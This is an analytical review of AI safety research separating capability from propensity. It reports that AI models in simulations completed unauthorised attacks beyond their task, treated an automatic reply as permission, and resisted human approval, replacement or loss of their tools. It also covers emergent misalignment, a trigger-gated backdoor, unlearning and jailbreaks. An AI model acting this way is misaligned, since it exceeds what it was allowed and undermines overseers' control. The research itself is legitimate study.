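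A later AISI exercise comes closer to measuring ability alone, because AISI assigned the models a hostile goal: to gain control of part of a well-defended simulated company network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had disabled the safeguards, that no human defenders were watching and that a setup mistake gave the models an easier start than intended. These limits make the result a poor guide to how a real company would fare, but they matter less for comparing the two models if both worked under the same conditions.

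The rates of unrequested attacks that AISI published in September 2026 are harder to interpret. AISI gave models a security task inside a simulation and recorded how often they completed an attack on software outside the task's scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, Sol in 6.3 per cent and an older model, GPT-5.5, in none. The classifiers that normally block such activity were off.

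Astra's rate is more than four times Sol's, but Astra isn't necessarily four times as inclined to attack. If, for illustration, both models began such an attack in 30 per cent of runs, Astra would have finished about 97 per cent of its attacks and Sol 21 per cent, and the whole gap would come from ability. If instead both finished every attack they began, the whole gap would come from propensity. Counting the attacks each model began, as well as those it finished, would help to separate ability from propensity.

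Other details suggest that both played a part. Astra was probably better at finishing what it started, since it succeeded on the company network. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in various kinds of unauthorised attack activity more often than the earlier models, so being better at finishing probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

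OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave each model difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether it went beyond the authorised target. Without the safeguards used in its public version, Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra also showed the more serious kinds of misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. AISI's and OpenAI's results could both be accurate, because a propensity can be strong in one situation and weak in another. OpenAI designed its test of difficult tasks after an incident in July 2026 in which its models broke into another company's systems. Training against similar failures could have lowered Astra's rate on that test without changing its behaviour in AISI's simulation.

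AISI says the main limitation of its September results is that the models may have detected that they were in a simulation and behaved differently. That would probably distort measures of propensity more than measures of ability. A model may attack a target more readily if there are signs that the target isn't real, but it still needs the skill to succeed.

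## Whether harmful ability has its own place inside a language model

AISI and OpenAI had to infer their models' abilities and tendencies from their behavior. Researchers can also change a model's parameters and see which abilities survive. If harmful ability has its own physical basis, they should be able to remove that basis and leave the model's other abilities intact. Doing so wouldn't settle how many capabilities there are, since abilities and their physical bases don't match one to one, but it would be better evidence about that than finding that two abilities usually occur together. Separability is the extent to which researchers can remove one capability from a system without damaging the others.

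### Removing parameters

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tried this on three openly available models: Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (14 billion and 32 billion). They compare their approach to the study of brain injuries, where doctors infer what a region does from what patients can no longer do once it is damaged.

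For each model, they disabled refusal and collected answers to 412 harmful requests. They then estimated, for every parameter, how much less likely these answers would become if the parameter were zero. A model's loss on an answer is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to that answer, so a higher loss means a less likely answer. Setting a parameter W to zero changes the loss L by approximately

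−W × ∂L/∂W

where ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as W changes. If W is 0.5 and the rate is −0.2, setting W to zero raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the answer roughly 10 per cent less likely. Hardly any single parameter matters that much.

Some of the top-scoring parameters presumably help a model write any sentence, and removing those would have ruined it. The researchers therefore also scored every parameter on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, and kept the ones that mattered most there. They set the remaining top-scoring parameters to zero. These were about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of all parameters, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 of the Llama model's 8 billion.

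An automated scorer rated answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a harmless reply, to 1, for a full and usable answer. With refusal disabled, the best removal that lowered trivia test scores by no more than 5 percentage points cut the average harm score by 82 per cent in the Llama model and by 95 and 91 per cent in the Qwen models. These requests came from the same collection as those used to choose the parameters. On 150 requests from a different collection, again with refusal disabled, the Llama model's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46 after the removal. Against five other kinds of jailbreak, the reductions ranged from 32 per cent to over 99 per cent. The removal had a large effect, but much harmful ability remained under the hardest conditions.

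The altered models did nearly as well as before on most tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. Their scores fell most on tests of following instructions, partly because they had become more cautious and refused requests they should have carried out. To check that the choice of parameters mattered, Orgad and colleagues removed the same number of other parameters of similar size from the same parts of each model, and almost nothing changed. Removing the parameters that came next in the ranking reduced harmful answers, but by less than removing the original set.

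### One component for many harms

The researchers also chose parameters using only one type of harm and tested the altered model on another. They excluded requests that fit both types, such as requests for software that steals personal data when comparing malware with privacy violation. Altering the parameters chosen from malware requests also affected the model's responses to requests for hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. Almost every other pairing gave the same result. The sets of parameters found from different harms overlapped substantially, but they shared almost none with a set found from trivia questions.

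When the researchers instead removed parameters chosen for their importance to trivia answers, trivia scores and harmful answers fell together, roughly in proportion. The method therefore can't cleanly remove every ability, although Orgad and colleagues don't claim that harm is the only one it can remove. Together, the two results bear on the burglar example, because they suggest that a harmful answer needs the same knowledge as a harmless one, plus a further component that harmless answers can mostly do without.

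That component is unlikely to be a skill. Writing malware requires programming ability, but writing hate speech doesn't. The altered models could still program, so the removal can't have worked by taking away the programming ability that malware requires. But malware and hate speech are alike in that developers train models to refuse both.

A test on harmless questions asking for financial advice supports this explanation. Models learn to refuse some requests about money, such as those for help with insider trading. The Llama model refused 2 per cent of the harmless questions before the removal and 70 per cent afterwards. The Qwen models still answered most of them, but the smaller one now apologised first in 73 per cent of cases and the larger in 46 per cent. The damage had spread to harmless questions close to the topics the models had learned to refuse.

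### How training makes the component separable

If refusal training produces the separation, harmful ability should be harder to remove from models that haven't had that training. This was true of the pretrained version of the Llama model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't gone through alignment training. Within the same limit of 5 points on the trivia test, and with the model still able to refuse, the best removal cut harmful answers by 48 per cent in the pretrained version and by 92 per cent in the aligned one. Harmful ability was nearly as separable in the pretrained Qwen models as in their aligned versions, but the pretrained models already refused many harmful requests, which suggests that their pretraining data included examples of refusal.

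OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, can be examined more closely because its developers published copies from successive stages of training. The table shows the largest cut in harmful answers that lowered the trivia test score by no more than 10 points. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal only for the last three stages.

| Stage of training | Cut in harmful answers, model can still refuse | Cut in harmful answers, refusal disabled |
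|---|---|---|
| First pretraining | 47.1% | – |
| Middle of pretraining | 54.7% | – |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | – |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Training on preferred answers | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After fine-tuning on example answers, most of the apparent separation depended on refusal, because the altered model produced fewer harmful answers largely by refusing more. When it couldn't refuse, the reduction in harmful answers shrank to 38.5 per cent. After the next stage of training, the reduction persisted even without refusal. So training seems first to teach a model to refuse and then to rearrange whatever produces harmful answers.

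Ten points is a large allowance for a model that answered only 33 to 45 per cent of the trivia questions correctly at the start. With an allowance of 5 points and refusal disabled, the last two stages still reached 83 and 73 per cent, against 38.5 per cent for the stage before them. A more serious problem is that later stages have also had more training of every kind. A comparison with an instruction-following model from Mistral, which had no explicit safety training, helps a little. With refusal disabled, removing parameters within the 5-point limit cut its harmful answers by 12 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for Llama. But the models came from different companies and differ in many other ways. Orgad and colleagues say that a controlled experiment would be needed to show which part of training is responsible.

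The results also depended on model size. The researchers couldn't separate harmful answers from general usefulness at all in the smallest Qwen model they tested, which had 1.5 billion parameters. They could at 7 billion, though with considerable drawbacks, and did so most cleanly at 14 and 32 billion. These are all small models by current standards, and the trend may not continue in much larger ones.

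### Producing harmful answers and understanding them

The altered models could still tell what was wrong with a harmful request. The Llama model scored 4.2 out of 5 for explaining why something was harmful, down from 4.6, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 3.9, down from 5.0. Both still recognised at least 90 per cent of harmful requests. The researchers had to bypass refusal to test this, because the altered models also refused nearly every request for an explanation. The Llama model also wrongly labelled 32 per cent of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2 per cent before it was altered.

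A model could also fail to understand harm while keeping the ability to produce harmful answers. In one version of the experiment, the researchers removed refusal from a Qwen model. It still produced harmful answers fluently but gave absurd explanations of why they were harmful. For example, it said a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous.

The parameters behind harmful answers are few, but they are scattered across the stack of layers that text passes through in a model, so "place" is a misleading word for what the researchers found. Refusal was more concentrated. Removing the refusal parameters from just five to seven consecutive layers, 11 to 16 per cent of the stack, had the same effect as removing them from every layer. When the researchers removed the parameters behind harmful answers, they had to do so in half the layers of the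 Llama model to match the effect of full removal, and in the Qwen models even half wasn't enough.

Fine-tuning the altered models on a small set of harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers. Such a small set could hardly have taught them programming or chemistry from scratch, so most of the knowledge must have survived the removal. But the altered models still got more low ratings when another model rated how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions. Their answers sometimes had the layout of harmful instructions without the substance.

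Orgad and colleagues claim only that the parameters they removed are necessary for much of a model's harmful output. Those parameters are not sufficient, because a model that keeps only them stops working altogether.

It is also uncertain whether the removal reduces skill or something closer to willingness. When the altered models couldn't refuse, they often produced repetitive nonsense, which probably wouldn't count as an attempt on Harding and Sharadin's account. The automated scorer gives low marks both for not attempting the task and for attempting it badly, so we can't tell from the scores which happened. The altered models resemble the honest locksmith, who picks locks well at work but can't make his hands hold the pick at a stranger's door.

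The distinct component therefore seems to concern producing answers that a model has learned not to give. This difference inside the model is real, but training created it and could presumably have created a similar one for a harmless subject that a developer had chosen to forbid.

### Removing knowledge from a shared field

Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain material. They target the knowledge itself, and they usually make the model worse at harmless tasks in the same field.

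In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) measured this with 2,583 pairs of texts covering 68 concepts, including encryption, fraud and chemical synthesis. Each pair shows a harmful and a harmless use of the same concept. They trained four models on both halves of every pair, then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half. Another model then rated, from 0 to 1, how harmful the answers to harmful questions were and how helpful the answers to harmless ones were. The difference between the ratings shows how well a model separates the two uses. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.1.

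| Treatment | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both halves, nothing removed | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Unlearning by gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Unlearning by RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the harmless half and on refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to assign lower and lower probability to the harmful texts. It worked, but it also removed most of the model's helpfulness. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disturbs the model's internal activity on harmful texts and is meant to leave its activity on harmless texts unchanged. It did best of the four methods on this model, but achieved only half the separation of a model never trained on the harmful half.

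That last comparison favors the model in the bottom row, which began as an aligned model and kept its training to refuse. Its low harmfulness may reflect refusal as much as a lack of harmful knowledge. An older OpenAI model also wrote the harmful texts while a newer one wrote the harmless ones, so a method might partly be separating two writing styles. Kale and Harris left out the most dangerous subjects, such as bioterrorism.

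Still, one of their findings is evidence against the idea that some subjects are entirely harmful. Whether a concept's harmful uses were easy to separate from its harmless ones depended more on the model than on the unlearning method. For automation, three of the four methods separated them well in a small Qwen model, but all four did so badly in Llama. If the concept itself caused the entanglement, the results for the two models should have been more similar.

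The same side effects appear in biology, where the stakes are higher. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on hazardous biology and ordinary virology questions, without answer options. RMU reduced the share of correct answers from 43 to 8 per cent on the hazardous questions and from 34 to 25 per cent on virology. A second method, negative preference optimization, reduced the hazardous share further, to 2.5 per cent, but also reduced the virology share to 5 per cent.

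A wrong answer could also be dangerous, which a test that counted only correct answers would have missed. Judges found usable hazardous detail in 14 per cent of the responses to hazardous questions after RMU and in 17 per cent after the second method.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, attributes the overlap to the way models represent language. Harmful and harmless work in a field use the same technical words, and a model's earlier layers handle both in much the same way. Models also pack more features into their internal activity than they have separate dimensions for, so changing one feature disturbs others. To prevent this, Ronchetti records the model's activity on harmless questions that closely match the hazardous ones, and allows only changes that leave the main patterns of that activity alone.

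In one model with 4 billion parameters, this cut the rate of harmful compliance from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent, with no loss on matched harmless questions. In another model of about the same size, the rate fell only from 30.6 to 23.3 per cent. Some separation is evidently possible after training, at least in small models, but how much varies widely between models.

Unlearning is also easy to undo. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), part of the International AI Safety Report, cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed it. A model that recovers so quickly probably still had the knowledge.

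The unlearning studies and the parameter-removal experiments mostly tested different things, so their results conflict less than they may seem to. Orgad and colleagues targeted harmful answers and checked for damage mainly with general tests, few of which covered subjects close to a forbidden one. When they tested a neighbouring subject, with the financial questions, they found damage too, and when they targeted factual knowledge, they couldn't remove it cleanly. Their results therefore support the unlearning studies' finding that knowledge is hard to divide into harmful and harmless parts.

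### Building a separation into the model

Developers can avoid the problem of removal by keeping the material out of the training data, which is called data filtering. Bengio and colleagues consider it promising, and suggest that it may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. That makes sense, because a model can learn to produce offensive text from almost any large body of ordinary writing, while building a weapon takes specialised knowledge. But the data sets are so large that developers can't be sure of catching everything, and some of what they would remove is valuable. Filtering out most code, for example, would leave a model of little use to programmers as well as hackers.

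In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compared filtering with a method that builds the separation into a single model. They measured how well a model predicted text on a given subject, then found the point in an ordinary model's training when it predicted that text equally well. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 means it is only as good as the ordinary model was after 60 per cent of its training.

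In a preliminary experiment, researchers trained small models on children's stories, leaving out some topics. A model trained with stories about alien encounters scored 0.99 on that topic, but only 0.65 on stories about deadlines, which it had never seen. Its score on deadlines was still well above zero because much of what makes those stories predictable is just English, which the model had learned from the other stories.

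They then studied virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. Filtered models predicted text in the excluded subjects worse than ordinary models did, and this gap widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Performance on the retained subjects stayed close to normal. The researchers think a larger model's progress in virology depends more on virology texts and less on general English, so withholding those texts harms its predictions more.

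With filtering, a developer who wants one model with virology and another without it has to train two. Roland and colleagues propose an alternative called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. They add small blocks of parameters to each layer of a model, one for each special subject, alongside a large shared core. When the model trains on virology, both the core and the virology block are active. The block always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only some of the time, about half in their main experiment. During ordinary training, they sometimes switch on a special block at random so that the core works well with or without it. A developer can later remove the virology block for the general public and keep it for a laboratory.

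The modular model, with 800 million parameters, performed about as well as five separately filtered models and used a fifth of their training compute. As the researchers raised a block's contribution from zero to full strength, the ability returned gradually, while performance in the core subjects stayed the same. They could also switch on all four blocks together without weakening any of them, even though the model had never trained with all four on.

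The modular model did better than filtering when half the training texts had no labels. It scored 0.60 on excluded subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtered models, and a lower score means more complete removal. Filtering fails here because it lets unlabelled virology texts through, and the model learns from them. The researchers suggest that once labelled texts have made a block of the modular model specialise in virology, much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts is stored in that block too, but they haven't yet confirmed this.

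Fine-tuning on a limited amount of the excluded material restored much less ability in the modular and filtered models than in the unlearned models. An attacker with enough data and computing power could still expect to recover some of it, even from a filtered model.

Nobody thinks Lisp is dangerous, but the method gave it a block of its own, as it did virology. Virology has a separate physical basis in this model because the researchers sorted the training texts by subject, and they could have done the same for cookery. The virology block also contains virology as a whole, including what a vaccine researcher needs. Removing it separates people who need virology from people who don't, which may be what a developer wants, but it doesn't separate the harmful uses of virology from the good ones. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that if a harmful capability overlaps heavily with a desirable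 one, perhaps no method can separate them cleanly.

The evidence has other limits. The researchers measured how well models predict text, which usually goes with ability but isn't the same as carrying out a dangerous task. They trained each model of 2 billion parameters or more only once, and the largest modular model gave an odd result on retained virology, which they attribute to its settings. They also don't know whether the separation would survive alignment training, which every commercial model goes through. It might not, given how much that training seems to have rearranged OLMo.

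### Marking hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues propose leaving hazardous knowledge in the model. They gave models extra training on biology texts, with a special marker before each sentence that an automatic scoring method rated as hazardous. They then trained the models to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse when it was absent. The company running the model never supplies the marker to the public, so the model refuses their hazardous questions. When users typed the marker into their own questions, the models refused slightly more often.

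On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 79 per cent to 18, while a combined score for ordinary biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell only from 80 to 74. Training the same model just to refuse lowered hazardous accuracy to 2 per cent, but the combined score dropped to 48. The marking lowered the combined score more in two of the smaller models. Llama's, for example, fell from 72 to 56, and its hazardous accuracy remained at 30 per cent.

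The large Qwen model was still far from precise when it had to write its own answers, refusing 88 per cent of the hazardous questions but also 30 per cent of the harmless virology questions. Plain refusal training was worse, with 48 per cent of the virology questions refused. Hazardous and harmless questions are similar in the internal activity they produce in these models, as well as in their wording. In a simplified map of that activity, 43 per cent of the virology questions fell within the region that held 90 per cent of the hazardous ones.

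The researchers then varied how much the model knew about the hazardous subject by setting the share of correct answers in what it learned under the marker at between 30 and 100 per cent. Models that knew more were better at refusing hazardous questions while still answering harmless ones on closely related topics. The correlation was moderate (0.54 over 24 training runs), but because the researchers set the share of correct answers themselves, it is better evidence that knowledge caused the improvement than a correlation between models that happened to differ. Aristotle likewise thought that learning to argue both sides helps an honest speaker refute unfair arguments.

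If this is right, removing hazardous knowledge could make a model worse at telling which questions are hazardous, and so more likely to refuse to answer a student's question about vaccines. The drawback of keeping the knowledge is that a marked model still has the capability and is only restrained from using it. Lee and colleagues therefore assume that the developer keeps the parameters private. They don't claim that marking would stop someone who had a copy of the model and could retrain it.

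## Whether training a skill for a bad end changes the agent

Retraining a model may change more than the trainer intended, and the same may be true of teaching a person. A boy who learns lock-picking from a burglar so that he can rob houses may gain only the skill, or the lessons may also make him a worse person.

### Any intelligence with any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to Aristotle's cleverness. A brilliant machine might therefore have no aim except to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom says "more or less" to allow for exceptions. A very simple mind might have no room for a complicated goal,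 and an intelligent agent that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is about which combinations of skill and aims are possible, not which ones training tends to produce. A superb lock-picker could have almost any aims, but lessons from a housebreaker might still corrupt nearly everyone who took them.

In 2022, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a serious objection to the orthogonality thesis, which usually appears in an argument that machines with superhuman general intelligence would be dangerous. They argue that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. A woman who noticed that she had spent ten years counting sand could ask whether it was worth doing. A machine that can't ask this lacks something that intelligent people have, and if a machine can ask it, we can't assume that it would keep its goal.

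A defender of Bostrom can answer that reflection needs a standard, and that a machine may have no standard except its existing goals. Korsgaard, in her reply to the case of the Mafioso, tried to show that reflection leads to morality wherever it starts. If arguments like hers fail, a reflective machine could examine its goal carefully and keep it. The objection is also weak against narrow skills, because nobody needs to reflect on their goals to open a lock.

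### Training models to write insecure code

The best-known evidence about what training tends to do comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025, with a later version in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They removed comments and variable names that might reveal it. The examples included no statement that the code was bad and no explanation of why anyone would write it.

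The researchers then asked the models about other things, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. The models sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or were deceptive. On eight questions the researchers had selected, the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, gave misaligned answers to the selected questions around 5 per cent of the time. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, names these two as the models in which the original paper found the strongest effects. The original paper's *Nature* version reports rates of up to about 50 per cent, reached by the newer GPT-4.1.

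Even so, only one in five of GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions was misaligned, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the model had simply become hostile. The training also probably didn't teach it much of a skill. GPT-4o could presumably already write insecure code when asked. After fine-tuning, it put flaws into more than 80 per cent of its programs without being asked. The training mainly changed a propensity, and other propensities changed with it.

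### The same code for a class

In a second version of the experiment, the user asks for insecure code and gives a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on computer security. The assistant replies with the same code as before. Models that learned from these examples gave almost no misaligned answers to the unrelated questions. Models that learned from secure code didn't either, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause the change.

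Practice at writing flawed code can't be enough either, because both groups of models had the same practice. Suppose two apprentices each fit a faulty lock, one to a display board in a classroom and the other to the door of a customer who thinks the lock is sound. Both learn the same skill, but only the second gets used to cheating people. The experiment on the models fits the view that a skill is distinct from the end it serves, and that the damage comes from the end.

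The difference appeared in what the model said about enslaving people, and nothing in the result suggests that a bad purpose gave it a different way of writing code. This counts against saying, as someone who holds the transformative view might, that a bad end has transformed the model. On that view, being rational changes an agent's other capacities.

But the two sets of examples differed in more than their stated purpose. In the original set, the user gets something worse than she asked for and nobody tells her, while in the teaching set she gets what she asked for. The cause could therefore be the deceit rather than the harmful end. Researchers could test this with examples in which the user openly asks for insecure code to attack someone. Betley and colleagues came close to this when they trained other models to comply with openly harmful requests. Those models gave far fewer misaligned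 answers to unrelated questions than the insecure-code models did. This makes deceit a better candidate than harm alone, although the two groups' training examples also differed in subject.

The teaching examples may also have changed the model less overall. Fine-tuning changes a model more when the model was unlikely to give the example answer. Suppose a model gives a flawed program a probability of 0.5 when the user asks for flaws and 0.01 when the user asks for a working program. Its loss is about 0.7 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. Training on the insecure code with no explanation would then change the parameters much more, and some of the broad change in behavior might come from the size of that update.

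Or the teaching examples may have caused a broad change that the tests missed. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions almost only when the marker was present, so anyone who tested it without the marker would have thought it harmless. A model trained on the teaching examples might similarly misbehave only when a prompt mentions a class. Researchers could check by asking it the unrelated questions in prompts that mention one.

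Models fine-tuned on insecure code still refused harmful requests much more often than models trained to comply with them, but they were also more likely to volunteer something harmful to a person who hadn't asked for it. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's safety alignment. If this means only that earlier training wears off, the insecure-code models should mainly have lost their refusals, and that loss wouldn't explain why they volunteered harm.

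### A character that comes with the code

Another explanation is that fine-tuning on dangerous code strengthens a malicious character the language model learned in pretraining. Pretraining text is by and about people of every kind, so the model can write in the voice of almost any of them. Honest programmers seldom provide dangerous code without warning the user, but malicious ones might. Fine-tuning on such code may therefore make the model write like a malicious person on other subjects too, such as ruling the world. The teaching examples wouldn't have this effect, because an honest teacher would write the same code for a class.

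*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports evidence for this. The researchers used a tool that divides a model's internal activity into many components, called latents, that each tend to be active on a certain kind of text. They then artificially increased individual latents to see how the model's answers changed. Increasing latent 10 pushed the original model furthest towards misalignment.

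In the pretraining text, this latent was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, it was most active on those meant to change how the model represents the assistant's character. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" latent and think it represents a simulated character with consistent traits, rather than a single trait such as rudeness.

That reading is an interpretation, since a latent that is active on villains' speech might be responding to tone or vocabulary. Increasing the latent's activation gives better evidence, because it shows that the latent can cause misaligned answers and doesn't just accompany them. If the persona account is right, fine-tuning on insecure code changes the role the model plays more than its abilities, much as casting an actor as a burglar doesn't make him better at opening locks. In Aristotle's terms, this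 is closer to a change in character than a change in capacity, though a persona that appears in a fifth of a model's answers is hardly a settled disposition.

### Learning the behaviour without the broader change

If the narrow behaviour and the broad change have different bases, researchers should be able to block one and leave the other. Orgad and colleagues tried this by scoring and removing parameters, as they had done for harmful answers. Their training examples contained bad medical advice, encouragement of dangerous sports or risky financial advice, not insecure code. For each subject, they fine-tuned a model and used its bad advice to choose which parameters to remove. They removed these, at most one in 10,000, from a copy that hadn't been fine-tuned, then fine-tuned that copy on bad advice.

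They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, badly misaligned and outside the subject of the training examples. By this measure, removing the parameters reduced misalignment in all three models and for all three subjects. It usually helped even when the parameters came from one subject and the fine-tuning used another, whereas removing random parameters of similar size didn't help. In one example, a user tells a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice that she has had enough of her husband. The version with all its parameters suggests stealing from him to gain leverage, and the version with parameters removed suggests couples therapy.

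The altered models still learned to give the bad advice. Orgad and colleagues asked each model 1,000 questions from its training subject, and another model rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the answers showed the trained behaviour. The average score was at most 0.54 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning it was high, and almost the same whether or not the researchers had first removed parameters. The test was demanding because it used the same questions the researchers had used to choose the parameters, and the removal was most likely to prevent learning on those questions.

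So a model can learn one kind of harmful behaviour without becoming a bad adviser on everything else. This is good evidence that the broad change isn't part of the narrow behaviour. But the researchers had to intervene to separate the two, so it doesn't show that they separate easily in ordinary training. The intervention also sometimes had side effects, as when removing the parameters for dangerous sports made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model significantly worse at programming.

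When the researchers instead removed the parameters behind harmful answers, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. Complying with a request for malware and telling a bored user to go street racing therefore seem to depend on largely different parameters. This agrees with Betley and colleagues' finding that their insecure-code models still refused many harmful requests. Even in these fairly small models, "the ability to do harm" doesn't correspond to a single component.

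### The same refusal for different reasons

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained models to behave well for different reasons. They wrote two lists of principles, which they call constitutions, both based on Aristotle. The virtuous constitution draws on the *Nicomachean Ethics* and describes an agent that judges every instruction for itself. The subordinate constitution draws on the account of natural slaves in the *Politics* and describes an agent that takes its ends from humans. A language model criticised and rewrote draft answers to fit one constitution or the other, and the researchers fine-tuned models on the results.

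When the user asked how to steal a wallet, the assistant refused under both constitutions. It appealed to integrity and sound judgement under the virtuous constitution, while under the subordinate one it said that it was an instrument under human authority and couldn't determine its own ends.

The researchers first used a small Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. They trained each version on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half rewritten answers to harmful requests. They then gave each version 779 statements about matters such as power, wealth and human oversight. They classed the virtuous version's answers as risky for 48 per cent of the statements, compared with 19 per cent for the subordinate version. With a second classification method, the figures were 58 and 33 per cent. On the 60 statements about wanting more capabilities, they were 75 and 30 per cent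 by the first method.

Models trained on similar behaviour, but with different reasons for it, gave different answers on other topics, as in the experiment with the security class. But here the training text included the reasons. A model that has written many times that it is only an instrument has practised answering something close to a question about power. The insecure-code examples gave no such practice, so they are more striking evidence that the effects of training can spread beyond what was trained.

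### Models asked to give up capabilities

Del Pinal and colleagues also tested how models respond when someone wants to remove their capabilities. They used 35-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, whose training included questions about power and oversight as well as requests for harmful help. They compared the versions trained on the two constitutions with a helpful-only version, trained on useful answers without a constitution.

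In one test, another model played a person with plausible authority who pressed the assistant for up to ten turns to give up things such as tools, permissions or computing power. A language-model judge scored the assistant's resistance from 1 (gave them up readily) to 10 (refused and took steps to keep them). In another test, the assistant read staff emails announcing that it would lose its main tool and its data feeds, and the researchers recorded how often it acted against the decision.

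| Test, on Qwen3.5 | Virtuous | Helpful-only | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in favour of having more capabilities | 50.0% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| Resistance in conversation, from 1 to 10 | 5.55 | 4.95 | 4.25 |
| Objected when the organisation withdrew its tools | 46.7% | 57.7% | 26.0% |

Most of these "capabilities" are more like a locksmith's picks than his skill, so a model that gives them up loses only specific abilities. The tests measure the strength of a model's propensity to keep its equipment.

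The conversation test had only ten scenarios about capabilities, and the difference there between the virtuous and subordinate models wasn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.085). The email test, with 480 responses from each model, showed a much clearer gap between those two, but the helpful-only model objected more often than the virtuous one. On a larger base model, Mistral-Large, the virtuous version objected in 50 per cent of responses, the helpful-only version in 53 per cent and the subordinate version in 17 per cent. So training for subordination made models readier to give up their tools, but there is little sign that training for virtue made them less ready than training for helpfulness alone.

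The virtuous model did resist more across all fifty scenarios of the conversation test, which included other demands, such as accepting oversight or replacement. Its resistance averaged 5.95, against 4.83 for the helpful-only model and 3.85 for the subordinate one. In one scenario, it decides which documents a law firm may withhold from the other side, and a junior partner wants a person to approve each decision. The model argues that its record is good and that checking every document would take too long. When he asks whether it will comply if the firm makes this a rule, it says no. The judge scored its resistance at 9.

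High scores can have an innocent explanation. The email test counts a polite request to reconsider the same as blackmail. The emails also take away the assistant's tools without reducing its duties, and a conscientious human employee would probably object to that. Some of the resistance may also come from the wording of the virtuous constitution, under which the assistant is to evaluate every instruction rather than treat it as a command. To check this, the researchers trained another model with a constitution that consisted of little more than "Be virtuous." It objected to losing its tools in 39 per cent of responses, compared with 47 per cent under the full constitution.

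To justify the paper's title, Del Pinal and colleagues argue that dispositions like these would endanger humanity in a far more capable system, because it would be harder to control. They acknowledge that their tests don't measure such a system's final goals. It might resist control and still want human beings to flourish.

The subordinate models, however, were the most likely to approve harmful actions, such as delaying a product recall. Across ten workplace scenarios, the subordinate Qwen model did so in 63 per cent of runs, the helpful-only model in 17.5 per cent and the virtuous model in 8.5 per cent. The differences were smaller with Mistral-Large, at 83, 78 and 63 per cent respectively. An agent that takes all its ends from other people is close to being a two-way capacity in their hands, as medicine is in a doctor's. It gives up its tools more readily when asked, but it also more readily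 helps someone who wants to do harm.

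## How laws and AI developers classify dangerous capabilities

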